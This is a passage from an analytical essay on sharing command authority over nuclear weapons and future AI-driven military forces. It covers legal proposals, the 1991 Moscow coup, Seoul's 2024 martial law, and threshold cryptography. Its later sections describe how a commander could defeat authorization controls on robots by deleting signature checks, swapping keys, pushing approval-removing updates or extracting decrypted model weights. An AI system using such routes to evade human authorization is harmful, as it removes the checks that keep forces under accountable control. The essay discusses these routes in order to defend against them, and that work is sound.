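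Ides answered that the President would be asking the committee whether the situation was serious enough for him to have the nuclear option at all, not how to fight. In his view, the first question calls for the kind of policy judgment that Congress makes. His answer seems right for a single decision to cross the nuclear threshold, but it would be harder to defend if the committee had to approve every target.

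Paul Warnke, a former arms control negotiator, asked Moore whether a treaty banning first use would bind the President. Moore said it would, but that a statute might be different because the Constitution gives Congress specific powers over international law. Ides had the stronger argument. A treaty cannot override the Constitution either, so if the choice of weapons belonged exclusively to the President, a treaty could not take it from him.

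Stone also cited George Washington's commission of 1775, which required him to follow the orders of Congress or a committee of Congress. The commission predates the Constitution, and there was no separate president at the time, which weakens it as evidence.

Betts and Waxman defend their plan by arguing that it helps ensure officers properly carry out the President's commands. This argument works well for the certificate of authenticity, which the President has every reason to want, but less well for the certificate of legality, which could stop an order he has undoubtedly given.

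### Youngstown and the will of Congress

Most lawyers would judge such a law by a test from *Youngstown*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action, uncertain when Congress has not spoken, and at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against Congress's will. An action against Congress's will is lawful only if the Constitution gives the power to the president alone, so that Congress cannot restrict it.

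The President may now be in the strongest legal position, because some lawyers read the 1946 Atomic Energy Act as permission from Congress to use nuclear weapons. The Act, under which presidents took the bombs from their civilian custodians, lets him have weapons delivered "for such use as he deems necessary." A law like Stone's or the Markey-Lieu bill would put him in the weakest position, and he would have to show that the decision to use nuclear weapons first was his alone.

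The precedents slightly favor Congress. Mulligan found no case of a court striking down an act of Congress for intruding on the President's power to conduct military operations. In 1804 the Supreme Court held that the seizure of a ship went beyond what Congress had allowed, even though the President might have had the power to order it if Congress had not legislated. But the early cases concerned which ships the navy could seize, not which weapons it could use. The Court also upheld Lincoln's blockade of southern ports, which he ordered without waiting for Congress, because a president must resist an attack. The Markey-Lieu bill is most vulnerable to this argument, since it would forbid a nuclear response even to a massive conventional attack on American soil. The blockade case is weaker support for overriding a statute, though, because Congress had not forbidden the blockade.

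Neither side can easily rely on Jackson. As Attorney General in 1941, he wrote that the Commander in Chief could "dispose of troops and equipment" in the way that best served the country's safety.

Courts may never decide whether the statute is constitutional, because judges often dismiss disputes over war powers as political questions or because the people suing have no standing. The officers who received the President's order might then have to decide for themselves within minutes. Moore feared a worse case, in which the committee refused, the President called the law invalid and fired one weapon, and Congress tried to impeach him while the enemy was deciding how to respond. Stone's draft had anticipated part of this problem by requiring the President to report to the committee every year, so that a refusal to report might bring the statute before a court in peacetime.

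The current bill's ban on spending relies on one of Congress's strongest powers, but it would make the launch illegal without making it any harder. Congress has already bought the missiles, which are in their silos, and the crews are on the payroll. Peter Raven-Hansen argued at the conference, which he chaired, that control over funds used to restrain presidents because wars took a long time to prepare, but that it is useless against a war that could be over in hours.

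### Chadha and the committee

Stone's committee faces a separate problem under *INS v. Chadha* (1983). In that case, the House of Representatives had voted to overturn the Attorney General's decision to let an immigrant, Jagdish Chadha, stay in the country. The Supreme Court ruled that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the President for signature or veto. If one house cannot do this alone, a committee of 14 members presumably cannot either.

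Stone replied in the plan's defense that the Court had condemned a shortcut because Congress had time to use its normal procedures, and that Congress might not have that time in a war. William Banks, a law professor who also defended the plan, said the committee would not be vetoing anything, because the law itself would ban first use and the committee would only lift the ban if the President asked. He thought that requiring the President's request also respected the purpose of presenting measures to him, though he admitted that bypassing the two houses was a harder problem. Turner answered that *Chadha* covers any act with legislative effect, whatever it is called, and that by Banks's reasoning Congress could give the same power to the head of a veterans' association.

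Charles Tiefer, a lawyer for the House, argued that *Chadha* applied to domestic affairs, where Congress delegates power under definite standards and courts review the results. Wars are too varied for such standards, and courts seldom review how presidents fight them. He added that the committee's leaders have their own mandate, because the people's representatives elect them.

Stephen Carter, another law professor, took a middle position that seems the most persuasive. He thought Congress could ban first use or set conditions for it, and that both houses together could vote to end a war. But 14 legislators are not Congress and cannot give or refuse its consent. A 1988 article in the Los Angeles Times, *President Isn’t Empowered to Use Nukes First*, raised the same objection on Congress's behalf, arguing that neither one person nor a small committee may put the whole nation at risk.

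Neither of the other plans has this problem. A declaration of war passes through both houses, and the Betts-Waxman certificates come from inside the executive branch. The committee is the only one of the three that is both fast and independent of the President, but it is also the most likely to fail in court. If a court struck down the committee but left the ban in place, a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons first would need approval from the full Congress, much as under the Markey-Lieu bill.

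A recent dispute suggests how a president might treat a committee's refusal. *Rep. Massie Joins Democrats in Attempt To Sue White House Over Iran War* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in June both houses passed a resolution directing President Trump to end the war with Iran, the first time they had used this procedure from the War Powers Act of 1973 to order an end to an unauthorized war. The President does not sign such a resolution, and the executive branch has long cited *Chadha* to argue that it does not bind him. The White House did not comply, and by July a group of members was trying to sue. *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (Finucane and Bridgeman, 2026) accuses Trump of disregarding constitutional limits and urges Congress to act more firmly. The armed forces could keep fighting because nothing they needed depended on Congress's vote. Crews could likewise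 carry out a nuclear order without the committee's approval if only a statute required it.

### Minutes, deterrence and dead key holders

The most common practical objection is speed. A president who learns that missiles are on the way has only minutes to decide, and Axios sees no clear way to build a system that can act almost instantly without giving one person sole authority. All three plans try to avoid this problem by requiring a second approval only for first use. A few minutes rarely decide a conventional war. Stone quoted 1973 testimony by Kenneth Rush, then Deputy Secretary of State, who thought it implausible that American nuclear forces in Europe would be overrun, destroyed or used within two days. The weapons there would take hours to release. The United States had also promised to consult its NATO allies before using them if time allowed, so a president who had time to talk to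 more than a dozen governments could presumably talk to 14 members of Congress.

This reply is strong, but the line between first use and retaliation is less clear than it sounds. Stone let the President act alone if he believed a nuclear attack was about to begin, even though he would then fire first. He admitted that in Europe a president might use this exception as a loophole. *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, a law journal article, also counts a response to a chemical or biological attack, or to a conventional attack that threatens the state's existence, as second use. Under Stone's plan, the President would need permission in all those cases. Whoever decides whether a launch counts as first use can therefore remove the need for a second approval. Only the 2025 Markey-Lieu bill gives that decision to named officials other than the President, and he can remove both of them.

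In 1984 the Pentagon's chief lawyer wrote to Stone that another procedural step would threaten NATO's ability to deter a Soviet attack. *The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017), a reply to Betts and Waxman, argues more broadly for keeping the present system because it has helped deter the use of nuclear weapons for more than seventy years. It is hard to know how much sole authority contributed to this. Stone thought the effect on deterrence would be small, since the committee could approve a strike in secret and the enemy could never count on a refusal. The President could also announce the committee's approval as a warning, which would be safer than firing a nuclear weapon as a demonstration. Lewis and Tertrais found that adversaries do not seem to regard collective decisions as less credible, which supports Stone's view.

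An enemy might also try to block a decision by killing a key holder, and the plans vary in how well they would survive this. Stone's committee could lose up to six of its 14 members and still approve a strike if the other eight agreed, or lose more if the law let a majority of the survivors decide. Betts and Waxman's designees could step in for a dead secretary, but each added designee is another person a president could pressure. The Markey-Lieu bill depends on a functioning Congress, which a single attack on the Capitol could disable. But an enemy that blocked first use this way would still face retaliation if it used nuclear weapons, except where the 2025 bill requires confirmation from an official who is dead.

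AI forces would need a similar line between urgent and deliberate uses. A machine that shoots down incoming missiles has no time to get approval, but a government can nearly always wait a day before sending robots into its own capital. Legislators could require approval for deliberate uses without slowing urgent ones, provided that the commander could not bypass the requirement simply by declaring that an attack was under way.

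## Contested orders in Moscow in 1991 and Seoul in 2024

Congress has not enacted any of these plans, so no president has tested them. The closest test of shared nuclear authority came in Moscow in August 1991, when plotters isolated one of the three men who held it. In South Korea's crisis in December 2024, by contrast, the president sent troops to the National Assembly and nobody held a key that could stop them, but the operation still failed.

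### Three briefcases

The Soviet president, defense minister and chief of the General Staff each had a briefcase, code-named Cheget, for giving nuclear orders. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin 2004) translates testimony about the system from a book by the prosecutors of the 1991 plotters. A leader used the briefcase to prepare and send permission for a nuclear strike, but it did not by itself enable any weapon. According to The Moscow Times, the president's message went to the General Staff and could order either an immediate strike or one that depended on confirmation that enemy missiles were on the way.

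It is unclear whether the three men needed one another's consent. Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who ran the General Staff division that served the president's briefcase, testified that disconnecting the briefcase disabled the whole command system, which would have given the president a veto. Valentin Stepankov, one of the prosecutors, told reporters that all three men could use the codes, which leaves open whether each could do so alone. The head of the Soviet defense industry commission said that the General Staff could retaliate without the president. These accounts would be compatible if the General Staff had a backup way to retaliate that did not use the briefcases.

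### A cut line in Crimea

President Mikhail Gorbachev was on vacation at Foros, in Crimea. Nine officers had come with him to run the nuclear briefcase and its communications, and three of them were always on watch in a guesthouse about 100 meters from his house. They took orders only from him, but the KGB, the Soviet security service, controlled the gates and the telephone lines.

At 4:32 p.m. on August 18, almost all of their equipment went dead. General Valentin Varennikov, who commanded the ground forces and had joined the plot, told the watch commander that this was how it should be and would last 24 hours. When the watch commander asked a KGB general what was going on, the general told him it was none of his business. The next morning in Moscow, a duty officer told Boldyrev that a rock slide had damaged the cable. Boldyrev doubted this because he had already heard on the radio that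 an Emergency Committee had taken power.

His superior then ordered him to bring the briefcase back to Moscow, but he could not telephone its crew until a deputy head of the KGB allowed the call. The crew flew back that evening with a terminal whose memory they had erased.

The plotters had removed the first key holder without touching the codes. The second, Defense Minister Dmitry Yazov, was one of the plotters. Tsypkin says that the third, General Mikhail Moiseyev, also supported the coup, but the Los Angeles Times (1991) corrected a story that had made the same claim, because nobody had established it. When Gorbachev made Moiseyev defense minister after the coup, he denied that Moiseyev had supported it. If Tsypkin is right, one conspiracy had isolated or recruited all three key holders within a day.

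Time's *Where Was the Black Box?* reported soon afterward that the plotters had held the release codes for 76 hours. This is less alarming given the crew's testimony that the terminal they brought back was useless. Tsypkin, citing a book by Valery Yarynich on nuclear command, adds that operators in Moscow switched off the other two briefcases after the president's vanished. Vice President Gennady Yanaev, whom the plotters had put in Gorbachev's place, should have received a backup under the succession rules. Only the military could activate it, and there is no evidence that they did.

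### What the service chiefs decided

The commanders of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force doubted that the coup would succeed. They reportedly agreed to keep the plotters' commands from reaching the nuclear forces and to switch the system to manual control.

The evidence for this agreement is thin. Tsypkin attributes it to "well-informed sources," and his footnote seems to refer to the memoir of Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the air force commander and one of the three, though it may refer to a study by Bruce Blair. The evidence for the commanders' doubts also comes from Shaposhnikov's memoir, and an officer writing after a failed coup has good reason to remember opposing it. The account of the cut line is better supported, because officers in Crimea and Moscow gave the prosecutors the same time for the break. Tsypkin mentions no attempt by the plotters to order a launch, so nobody tested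 the commanders' resolve.

Tsypkin concludes that technical barriers made it practically impossible for one faction to seize the nuclear forces, and that the system's weakness was political. The KGB ran the president's telephones, and the officers around the nuclear briefcase were used to deferring to the agency. Foreign officials were less confident. According to the National Security Archive (2021), Senator Sam Nunn discussed control of the weapons with Gorbachev on September 2, 1991, and was not reassured.

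Boris Yeltsin later broke up the KGB, and the presidential guards and communications ended up in a service that answers only to the president. As far as Tsypkin knows, the Russians left the briefcase system unchanged. Key holders for AI forces could have the same weakness, since anyone able to cut their connection could prevent them from approving or refusing anything.

### Six hours in Seoul

South Korean law required the Cabinet to deliberate, and the prime minister and relevant ministers to sign, before a president declared martial law. President Yoon Suk Yeol called 11 Cabinet members to his office, where several of them say he simply informed them of his decision. He called nine others too late or not at all. He then falsified the official proclamation to hide the lapse and later destroyed it. ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports that he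 received seven years in prison for these acts and for using his security forces to resist arrest.

The missing signatures did not delay the troops, and Prime Minister Han Duck-soo did not stop Yoon. According to JURIST's *Former South Korea PM sentenced to 23 years* (2026), the trial court found that Han had used a Cabinet meeting to make the decree appear to follow proper procedure. According to Newsday (2026), the court said he joined in because he believed the rebellion might succeed. An appeals court later cut his 23-year sentence by eight years.

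Yoon declared martial law on television at 10:28 p.m. on December 3, 2024. About 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances to the National Assembly, according to I-CONnect, a constitutional law blog. At 11:25 p.m. Yoon's government named the army chief of staff, Park An-su, as martial law commander, and a decree banning political activity followed. More than 200 soldiers arrived around midnight.

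The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. In its verdict, available in English as *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, the court found that he called the national police chief six times, and that the chief then ordered a complete blockade. Some soldiers came by helicopter, and some broke windows to get into the main building. Yoon told the special warfare commander that the lawmakers did not seem to have a quorum yet, and that his men should break down the doors and "drag out all the people in there." The defense minister also told the counterintelligence commander to locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the speaker and the party leaders.

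Some lawmakers climbed over the wall. About two and a half hours after the declaration, the Assembly used its constitutional right to demand an end to martial law, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. The troops withdrew soon after the vote. Al Jazeera's *South Korean court reduces Han Duck-soo's prison term in martial law case* (2026) reports that the episode lasted about six hours.

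### Who slowed the order

The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to the "passive performance of duties by the military and police." The finding is well supported. Hong notes in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that the court heard 16 witnesses and ruled unanimously. But the court did not single out any officer for refusing orders.

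In September 2026 a Seoul court convicted five senior commanders. Yoon had told Lee Jin-woo, the head of the Capital Defense Command, to have lawmakers carried out of the chamber one by one. NewsTomato's *First Guilty Verdicts for Military Leaders Who Joined in Martial Law* (2026), a Korean report, says that Lee passed the order on to his troops just before the vote. The troops used no direct force. Choi (2026), in *Martial Law Commanders All Get Prison Terms*, reports that the court gave Lee some credit for sending his men unarmed, but attributed the lack of force to passive field commanders and soldiers and to the citizens who resisted them.

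Park banned the special forces from using tasers and blank rounds, and the court reduced his sentence because of this. But he also issued the decree, asked the police to close off the Assembly, and raised no objection although he could see there was no emergency.

The courts' findings only partly support Forethought's example of commanders who refused orders. The five commanders received prison terms of between nine and 18 years, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). Of two officers who led troops at the Assembly, a colonel had received 12 years and a brigadier general 10 in August, according to Segye Ilbo's *Court Sentences Kim Hyun-tae to 12 Years for Joining in Martial Law* (2026). Much of the resistance came from lower-ranking soldiers, who largely did the job slowly. This is safer for a soldier than open refusal because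 a superior cannot easily tell it from confusion.

### How far the contrast holds

In Moscow the plotters had to recruit or isolate only three key holders, and they managed this with at least two of them in a day. In Seoul, Yoon needed hundreds of people to act quickly, and he could not recruit or isolate them all in advance. One conspiracy can gain control of a few formal keys, but a large number of people can collectively stall an order even if none of them holds a key.

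The two cases overlap more than this suggests, though. If the reports from Moscow are accurate, operators and service chiefs without a nuclear briefcase also helped keep the plotters away from the nuclear forces. In Seoul, the soldiers' slowness would not have ended martial law by itself. It gave the Assembly about an hour after they arrived to use its formal power to vote against martial law. If lawmakers had lacked that power or needed a week to use it, Yoon could have found more willing troops.

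Soldiers and police also cannot be relied on to refuse orders. On the same night, soldiers entered the National Election Commission without a warrant, took the phones of the staff on duty and filmed the computer systems. Police sealed off the Assembly. In 1980, South Korean paratroopers obeyed orders to crush protests in the city of Gwangju and killed many civilians.

Yoon's troops had obeyed an earlier order as well. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports an appeals court ruling of December 4, 2026, on the drones he had sent into North Korea. The court found that he wanted to provoke an attack to create a pretext for martial law. The flights needed only a specialized unit, and the people who launched the drones may not have known what they were for. Because the unit worked in secret, citizens could not gather to object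 as they later did at the Assembly. More military operations would be like this if AI forces carried them out.

Some of the restraint in Seoul came from those in command. When a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison in February 2026, it took into account that his plan was not very sophisticated and that there had been efforts to limit live ammunition and physical force. A more careful plotter would choose his units better and tell them less. The judgment against Yoon is not final, and the appeals court will rule on January 26, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).

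### What machines would need

An operation that depends on many machines would be less likely to stall than one that depends on many soldiers. Suppose that ten units must all do their part for an operation to succeed, and that each has a 20% chance of stalling. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one stalls is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If all ten run the same AI model and receive the same order, they will probably all stall or all comply, so the chance stays near 20%. Soldiers are not fully independent either, since they watch one another, but each still makes a separate decision. Training the AI to refuse unlawful orders could raise the 20%, but a plotter would still need to change only one decision.

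A machine force would therefore need systems that evaluate orders differently, with no one person able to alter them all, and protection against quick replacement. Yoon had no time to replace his soldiers, but a commander who could reload a robot's software in minutes could remove whatever made it hesitate before repeating the order.

The machines would need enough information to recognize what they were doing. Soldiers at the Assembly could see the building and the people in front of them. At Yoon's trial, the court acquitted two defendants for lack of evidence that they knew the purpose of the operation. A robot given only a route and a set of coordinates would have no information about that purpose.

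According to Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026), the court treated sending the army to the Assembly as the decisive act. A safeguard that only kept robots from firing would therefore not be enough. The court declined to treat an unlawful declaration of martial law as insurrection in itself, because that might deter presidents from commanding the army in a real emergency. The same distinction could limit the harm done by building delays into a machine force. Robots could respond quickly to an invasion but move slowly, or stop, when someone sends them toward a legislature or when unarmed people block their way.

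O'Keefe and colleagues ask when friction from human decisions is essential to liberty. Events in Seoul suggest that it is essential at least when it gives another branch of government time to act. The simplest way to keep that friction is to keep people in jobs the force cannot do without, such as dispatching, arming and maintaining the machines. This would require many people, from different units, who knew where the machines were going. Employing them would reduce the savings from automation, and they might still obey, like the soldiers in Seoul.

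## Threshold-key schemes

A threshold scheme lets any k of n holders use a key, so it does not depend on any one holder. In Moscow in 1991, by contrast, coup plotters disabled the president's nuclear briefcase by cutting off one man and his crew. Minuteman launch equipment applies a similar rule to threshold schemes by counting votes, whereas in the basic cryptographic scheme the key does not exist in usable form until enough holders combine their shares.

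Ordinary locks are a poor way to require a minimum number of keyholders. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret*, which introduced his threshold scheme in 1979, starts with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. For each possible group of five, there must be a separate lock that none of them can open. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

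### Two points and a line

Shamir's scheme uses a curve instead of locks. Suppose the secret is the number 30. A trusted dealer draws a line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at 30 and has a random slope, say 7, so its height at any x is 30 + 7x. The first holder's share is the height at x = 1, which is 37. The second holder's share is the height at x = 2, which is 44, and the third's is the height at x = 3, which is 51.

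Any two holders can work out the line from their shares. For example, the line rises by 14 between the first share, 37, and the third, 51. Those shares are two steps apart, so the line rises by 7 per step and crosses the vertical axis at 30, one step before the first share. A holder who has only the 37 can't tell where the line crosses the axis, because lines through a single point can cross it anywhere.

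To require three holders, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general the dealer picks a polynomial

q(x) = a₀ + a₁x + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

in which a₀ is the secret and the other coefficients are random, and gives holder number i the value q(i). Any k values determine the polynomial and therefore a₀.

With ordinary whole numbers, a single share would still reveal something about the secret. The second holder, who has 44, would know that the secret is even, because it equals 44 minus twice a whole number. Shamir therefore works modulo a prime number, so numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, they run from 0 to 96, and 100 becomes 3. Every number can then be divided by any number except zero (half of 1 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1). For each of the 97 possible secrets, exactly one slope fits the second holder's 44, so all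 97 remain equally likely.

Every possible secret fits a single share equally well, so the protection does not depend on limits to an attacker's computing power. Anyone could guess a number between 0 and 96, so real schemes use far larger ones. In the late 1980s, Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories considered 100 bits, or about 10³⁰ possibilities, unquestionably safe from guessing. He also pointed out that hardly anyone can memorize a random number that long. The holders therefore have to keep their shares on a card or in a device, which somebody can steal.

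The dealer can limit the damage from theft by drawing a new line through the same secret. If the new line is 30 + 50x, the shares become 80, 33 and 83. A spy who took 37 from the first holder last year and 33 from the second this year would draw a line that crosses the axis at 41 instead of 30. But two holders who both kept last year's shares could still combine them to recover the secret, because it has not changed. Changing the secret as well would be safer after an election that replaced several key holders.

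Some people can also be given more shares than others. In one of Shamir's examples, a company requires three shares to sign a check and gives its president three, each vice president two and each other executive one, so the president can sign alone. A government could likewise give one official enough shares to authorize its robots alone, and still truthfully announce that three shares were required.

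### Keys from separate branches

A plain threshold scheme treats all shares alike, so it is poorly suited to a constitutional division of powers. Suppose three officials from the executive and four from the legislature hold one share each, and any four of the seven can release a force. The four legislators could then release it without the executive, and the three executive officials would need only one legislator to agree. Of the 35 groups of four that could act, only 18 include two people from each branch.

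Simmons (1990), in *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, solved the problem of requiring approval from separate groups with what he called compartmented schemes. He treated threshold schemes as a generalization of the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. His main example is a treaty under which some action needs the agreement of both the United States and the Soviet Union. Each country has a team at the site and trusts its members, but not unconditionally, so at least two of them must agree before the country's consent counts. The action must remain impossible even if every American controller and one Soviet controller agree to it.

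The seven officials can have the same protection. Suppose the secret that unlocks the force is 42, still modulo 97, split into 30 for the executive and 12 for the legislature. The executive's shares lie on the line already described, 30 + 7x, so its three holders have 37, 44 and 51. The legislature's shares lie on the line 12 + 20x, so its four holders have 32, 52, 72 and 92.

Suppose the first and third executive holders agree, along with the second and fourth legislators. The executives recover 30 as before. The legislators' line rises from 52 to 92 in two steps, or 20 per step. Two steps back from 52, it crosses the axis at 12. Adding 30 and 12 gives 42. Any other two from each group would get the same answer.

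Together, the three executives learn that their half is 30 but nothing about the secret. The legislature's half could be any number from 0 to 96, and each would give a different secret. Bribing one legislator does not help them, because every possible secret still fits the number that legislator hands over. For example, if the first legislator hands over 32, the secret could be 50, with the legislature's half being 20 and its slope 12, which add up to 32.

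Simmons also described a construction in which the two groups' lines together define a larger geometric object instead of producing numbers to add. He showed that this construction always requires more information from the holders than adding the numbers does.

A dishonest holder can still block an action while appearing to support it. If the second legislator enters 53 instead of 52, the calculation gives 14 for the legislature's half and 44 for the secret. The force stays locked, and nobody can tell from the result who entered the wrong number. Simmons proposed collecting more shares than the minimum to detect false ones and recover from them. He also wanted holders to get confirmation that they had the right answer when its effects would be far away. Otherwise, a missile crew might learn that the warhead was still locked only when it reached the target.

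### Shares that do nothing until activated

Simmons's later paper, *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, deals with a problem that Eisenhower had addressed through predelegation. An enemy might destroy a headquarters before it could send its subordinates the codes they needed. Simmons imagines a missile battery with twelve officers. In peacetime only their superior should be able to enable a launch, but in a crisis he might want any two of the twelve to be able to do it, in case he is killed. Sending twelve long secret numbers over congested lines at that moment could easily lead to mistakes.

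His solution is to hand out the shares in advance but make them useless until the superior sends one more number. Until then, all twelve officers could pool their shares and know no more than a stranger would. The superior must also be able to take the permission back, which requires changing the code that the missile accepts, either automatically, perhaps once a day, or when someone enters a recall order.

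The seven officials' scheme can work this way with the legislature in the superior's role. If the force's code today is 42, the legislature releases its 12, and any two executives can supply the remaining 30. If tomorrow's code is 60, the legislature must release 30 instead. The executives keep the same shares, and reusing today's 12 would produce 42, which the machines would no longer accept. A legislature could renew permission for a whole force with one number a day, which is much more practical than approving every flight. But it would have to keep the list of future codes secret from the executive, and on any day when it had released its number, any two executives could use the force as they liked.

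### Signing without assembling the key

Shamir's scheme is vulnerable when enough holders combine their shares, because the whole key then exists in one place. In his check-signing example, a device rebuilds the company's key, signs the check and destroys the copy. Whoever controls the device then could keep the key and sign checks alone from that point on. A commander who obtained one proper approval for AI forces could likewise keep the unlocking code, at least until it changed.

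Threshold signatures remove this moment. A digital signature is a number that only someone with a private key can compute for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. In a threshold signature, each holder uses a share to compute part of the signature, and a coordinator combines the parts without anyone ever computing the private key. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies one such protocol.

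The executive's shares can show roughly how it works. When the shares lie on a straight line, twice the first minus the second gives the secret, and here 2 × 37 − 44 = 30. A Schnorr signature, the kind FROST produces, contains the result of multiplying the private key by a number derived from the message and then adding a random number. Suppose the number derived from this message is 5.

- The first holder picks the random number 10 and sends 10 + 5 × 2 × 37, which is 89 modulo 97.
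- The second holder picks 20 and sends 20 − 5 × 44, which is 91.
- The coordinator adds them and gets 83.

A single signer with the key 30 and the random number 30 would also have got 83, because 30 + 5 × 30 = 180, which leaves a remainder of 83 when divided by 97. The random numbers hide each holder's share from the coordinator. The real protocol uses enormous primes and two random numbers per holder. Holders commit to their random numbers in an opening round, which prevents certain forgeries. They must never reuse a random number, because others could then work out the key.

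For AI forces, the main advantage is that each signature is valid for only one message. A PAL code unlocks a weapon for whoever has it, whereas a signed order could name a unit, an area and an expiry date, and changing any of them would make the signature invalid. The order would also need a serial number so that nobody could reuse it. FROST by itself cannot require signers from each branch of government, but each machine could carry one public key for the executive and another for the legislature and require both signatures.

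If a single dealer creates the key shares, that dealer has seen the whole key, so it would matter a great deal whether the dealer was a defense contractor or a court. Alternatively, the holders can generate the key jointly, so that no one ever has all of it.

The coordinator needs no secrets but chooses which holders to ask. If any three of five can sign, an executive official acting as coordinator could ask the three most compliant. A holder can spoil an attempt by sending a bad contribution. Unlike in Shamir's scheme, the coordinator can identify that holder and try again without them.

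A large quantum computer could break FROST by working out the private key from the public one. This matters for military machines that may stay in service for decades. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is looking for alternatives. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invites designers to submit threshold versions of NIST's existing standards, including the quantum-resistant ones, as well as new designs. By October NIST had listed 60 proposals over three rounds of previews, including FROST and several threshold versions of ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant signature standard. Full submissions come next, and NIST intends to use them to inform later recommendations, so official standards are probably some way off.

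### What extra holders buy

Brandão and Peralta write that a threshold scheme is secure only while the number of corrupted parties stays below a limit. The chance that it does depends on the people involved. Suppose that each holder, independently of the others, has a 0.9 probability of being reachable when a proper order needs approval and a 0.05 probability of having their share controlled by an attacker.

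If two holders must both approve, the scheme works 0.9², or 81%, of the time, and an attacker can breach it 0.05², or 0.25%, of the time. If any three of five can approve, it works whenever no more than two are out of reach:

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 99.1%

The same sum with 0.05 in place of 0.9 and 0.95 in place of 0.1 gives a breach risk of about 0.12%. The larger scheme is better on both counts, an improvement that choosing between one key and two could not achieve. Shamir recommended this kind of arrangement, with n equal to 2k − 1, because it survives the loss of almost half the shares and the theft of almost half. The drawback is that a single holder can no longer veto an order, because blocking it requires three of the five to refuse.

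If there is also a 5% chance that one power replaces every holder with its own people, the breach risk of the three-of-five scheme rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0012, or about 5.1%.

| Who must approve | Works | Breached, independent holders | Breached, with a 5% chance that one power replaces everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One holder | 90% | 5% | 9.8% |
| Both of two | 81% | 0.25% | 5.2% |
| Any three of five | 99.1% | 0.12% | 5.1% |
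| Two of three executives and two of four legislators | 96.8% | 0.01% | 5.0% |

Nearly all the risk in the last column comes from a single event, the replacement of the holders, and adding holders cannot bring it below 5%. Shamir proved that two shares are useless when three are required, but his proof does not ensure that the holders are independent, so it offers no protection if one person appoints all five.

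Compartments help if the appointments are really separate. Suppose the appointing authority can replace the three executives but not the four legislators. It would still need two of the legislators' shares to breach the scheme, so the overall risk falls to about 0.08%. The 5% figure is only an illustration, since the probabilities for a real government are hard to know. But the gap between 5% and 0.08% is large enough that a designer should probably worry more about who appoints the holders than about how many there are.

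### The Bybit theft

Key holders can also fail together even if nobody has replaced or bribed them. Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept funds in an offline wallet that required approval from several authorized signers. In February 2025, thieves emptied it of about $1.5 billion. The FBI said North Korea was responsible (Reuters, *FBI says North Korea was responsible for $1.5 billion ByBit hack*, 2025).

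The thieves had tampered with the web interface through which the signers reviewed transactions, according to NCC Group's *In Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, so they did not need to break the signatures or steal the signers' keys. The screen showed what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the actual request handed over control of the wallet. The signers had another chance to catch this on the separate hardware devices that held their keys, but Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they approved without verifying the full details there. Staff realized something was wrong only after the money had gone, according to Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*.

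The signers had separate keys but relied on the same interface. If a shared screen has a 2% chance of showing false information, that chance stays at 2% however many people look at it. If three signers used displays from unconnected suppliers, each with the same 2% chance, all three would be deceived only about once in 125,000 times, as long as each signer looked at their own display.

A signature proves that the holders' keys approved a particular string of data, but not that the display described that data accurately. The holders have to find out for themselves what the data means. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check each message rather than sign whatever arrives, but leave the method to the system's builders. In a payment system, the signers can compare an amount and an address. A legislator asked to approve the movement of forty vehicles to a set of coordinates would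 need at least an independent map and some idea of why the vehicles were going there.

The request that the Bybit signers approved also changed the wallet's rules. As BlockSec points out, an approved transaction can replace the program that checks signatures, after which the original signers' approval is no longer needed. The equivalent for AI forces would be a software update. Key holders might carefully examine an order to send robots to the capital but approve a maintenance patch with little scrutiny, even if it removed the need to ask them. It would make sense to require more approvals for changing the approval rules than for authorizing an order, and to have outside engineers read the code before key holders approve it.

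### A machine that checks

Requiring a signature restrains a robot only because the robot's software checks the signature against a stored public key and refuses to act if the check fails. Someone who can rewrite the software could delete that check, or replace the stored key with their own so that the robot accepts their signature and obeys them. The holders' shares would still be safe but would no longer restrain the robot, just as the Minuteman locks were still in place when the panels read all zeros.

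Secret sharing has an advantage over signatures here because the shares can protect a key that decrypts something the robot needs to run, such as the weights of its AI model, for which some researchers have proposed dual authorization. Deleting a check would not let the robot run, because the weights would still be encrypted. But once the holders have unlocked the weights, the robot's memory contains a readable copy, which a commander with good engineers might extract. The call by Brandão and Peralta covers threshold decryption, which keeps the key in pieces but cannot protect the data after decryption.

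Designers could use both methods, with encryption for machines in storage and signed orders for machines in use. That would protect a depot from sudden seizure better than it would protect a force already in the field. A missing signature check would also be hard to notice there, because a robot that no longer verifies signatures still carries out every properly signed order.

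## Proposals to distribute command of AI forces

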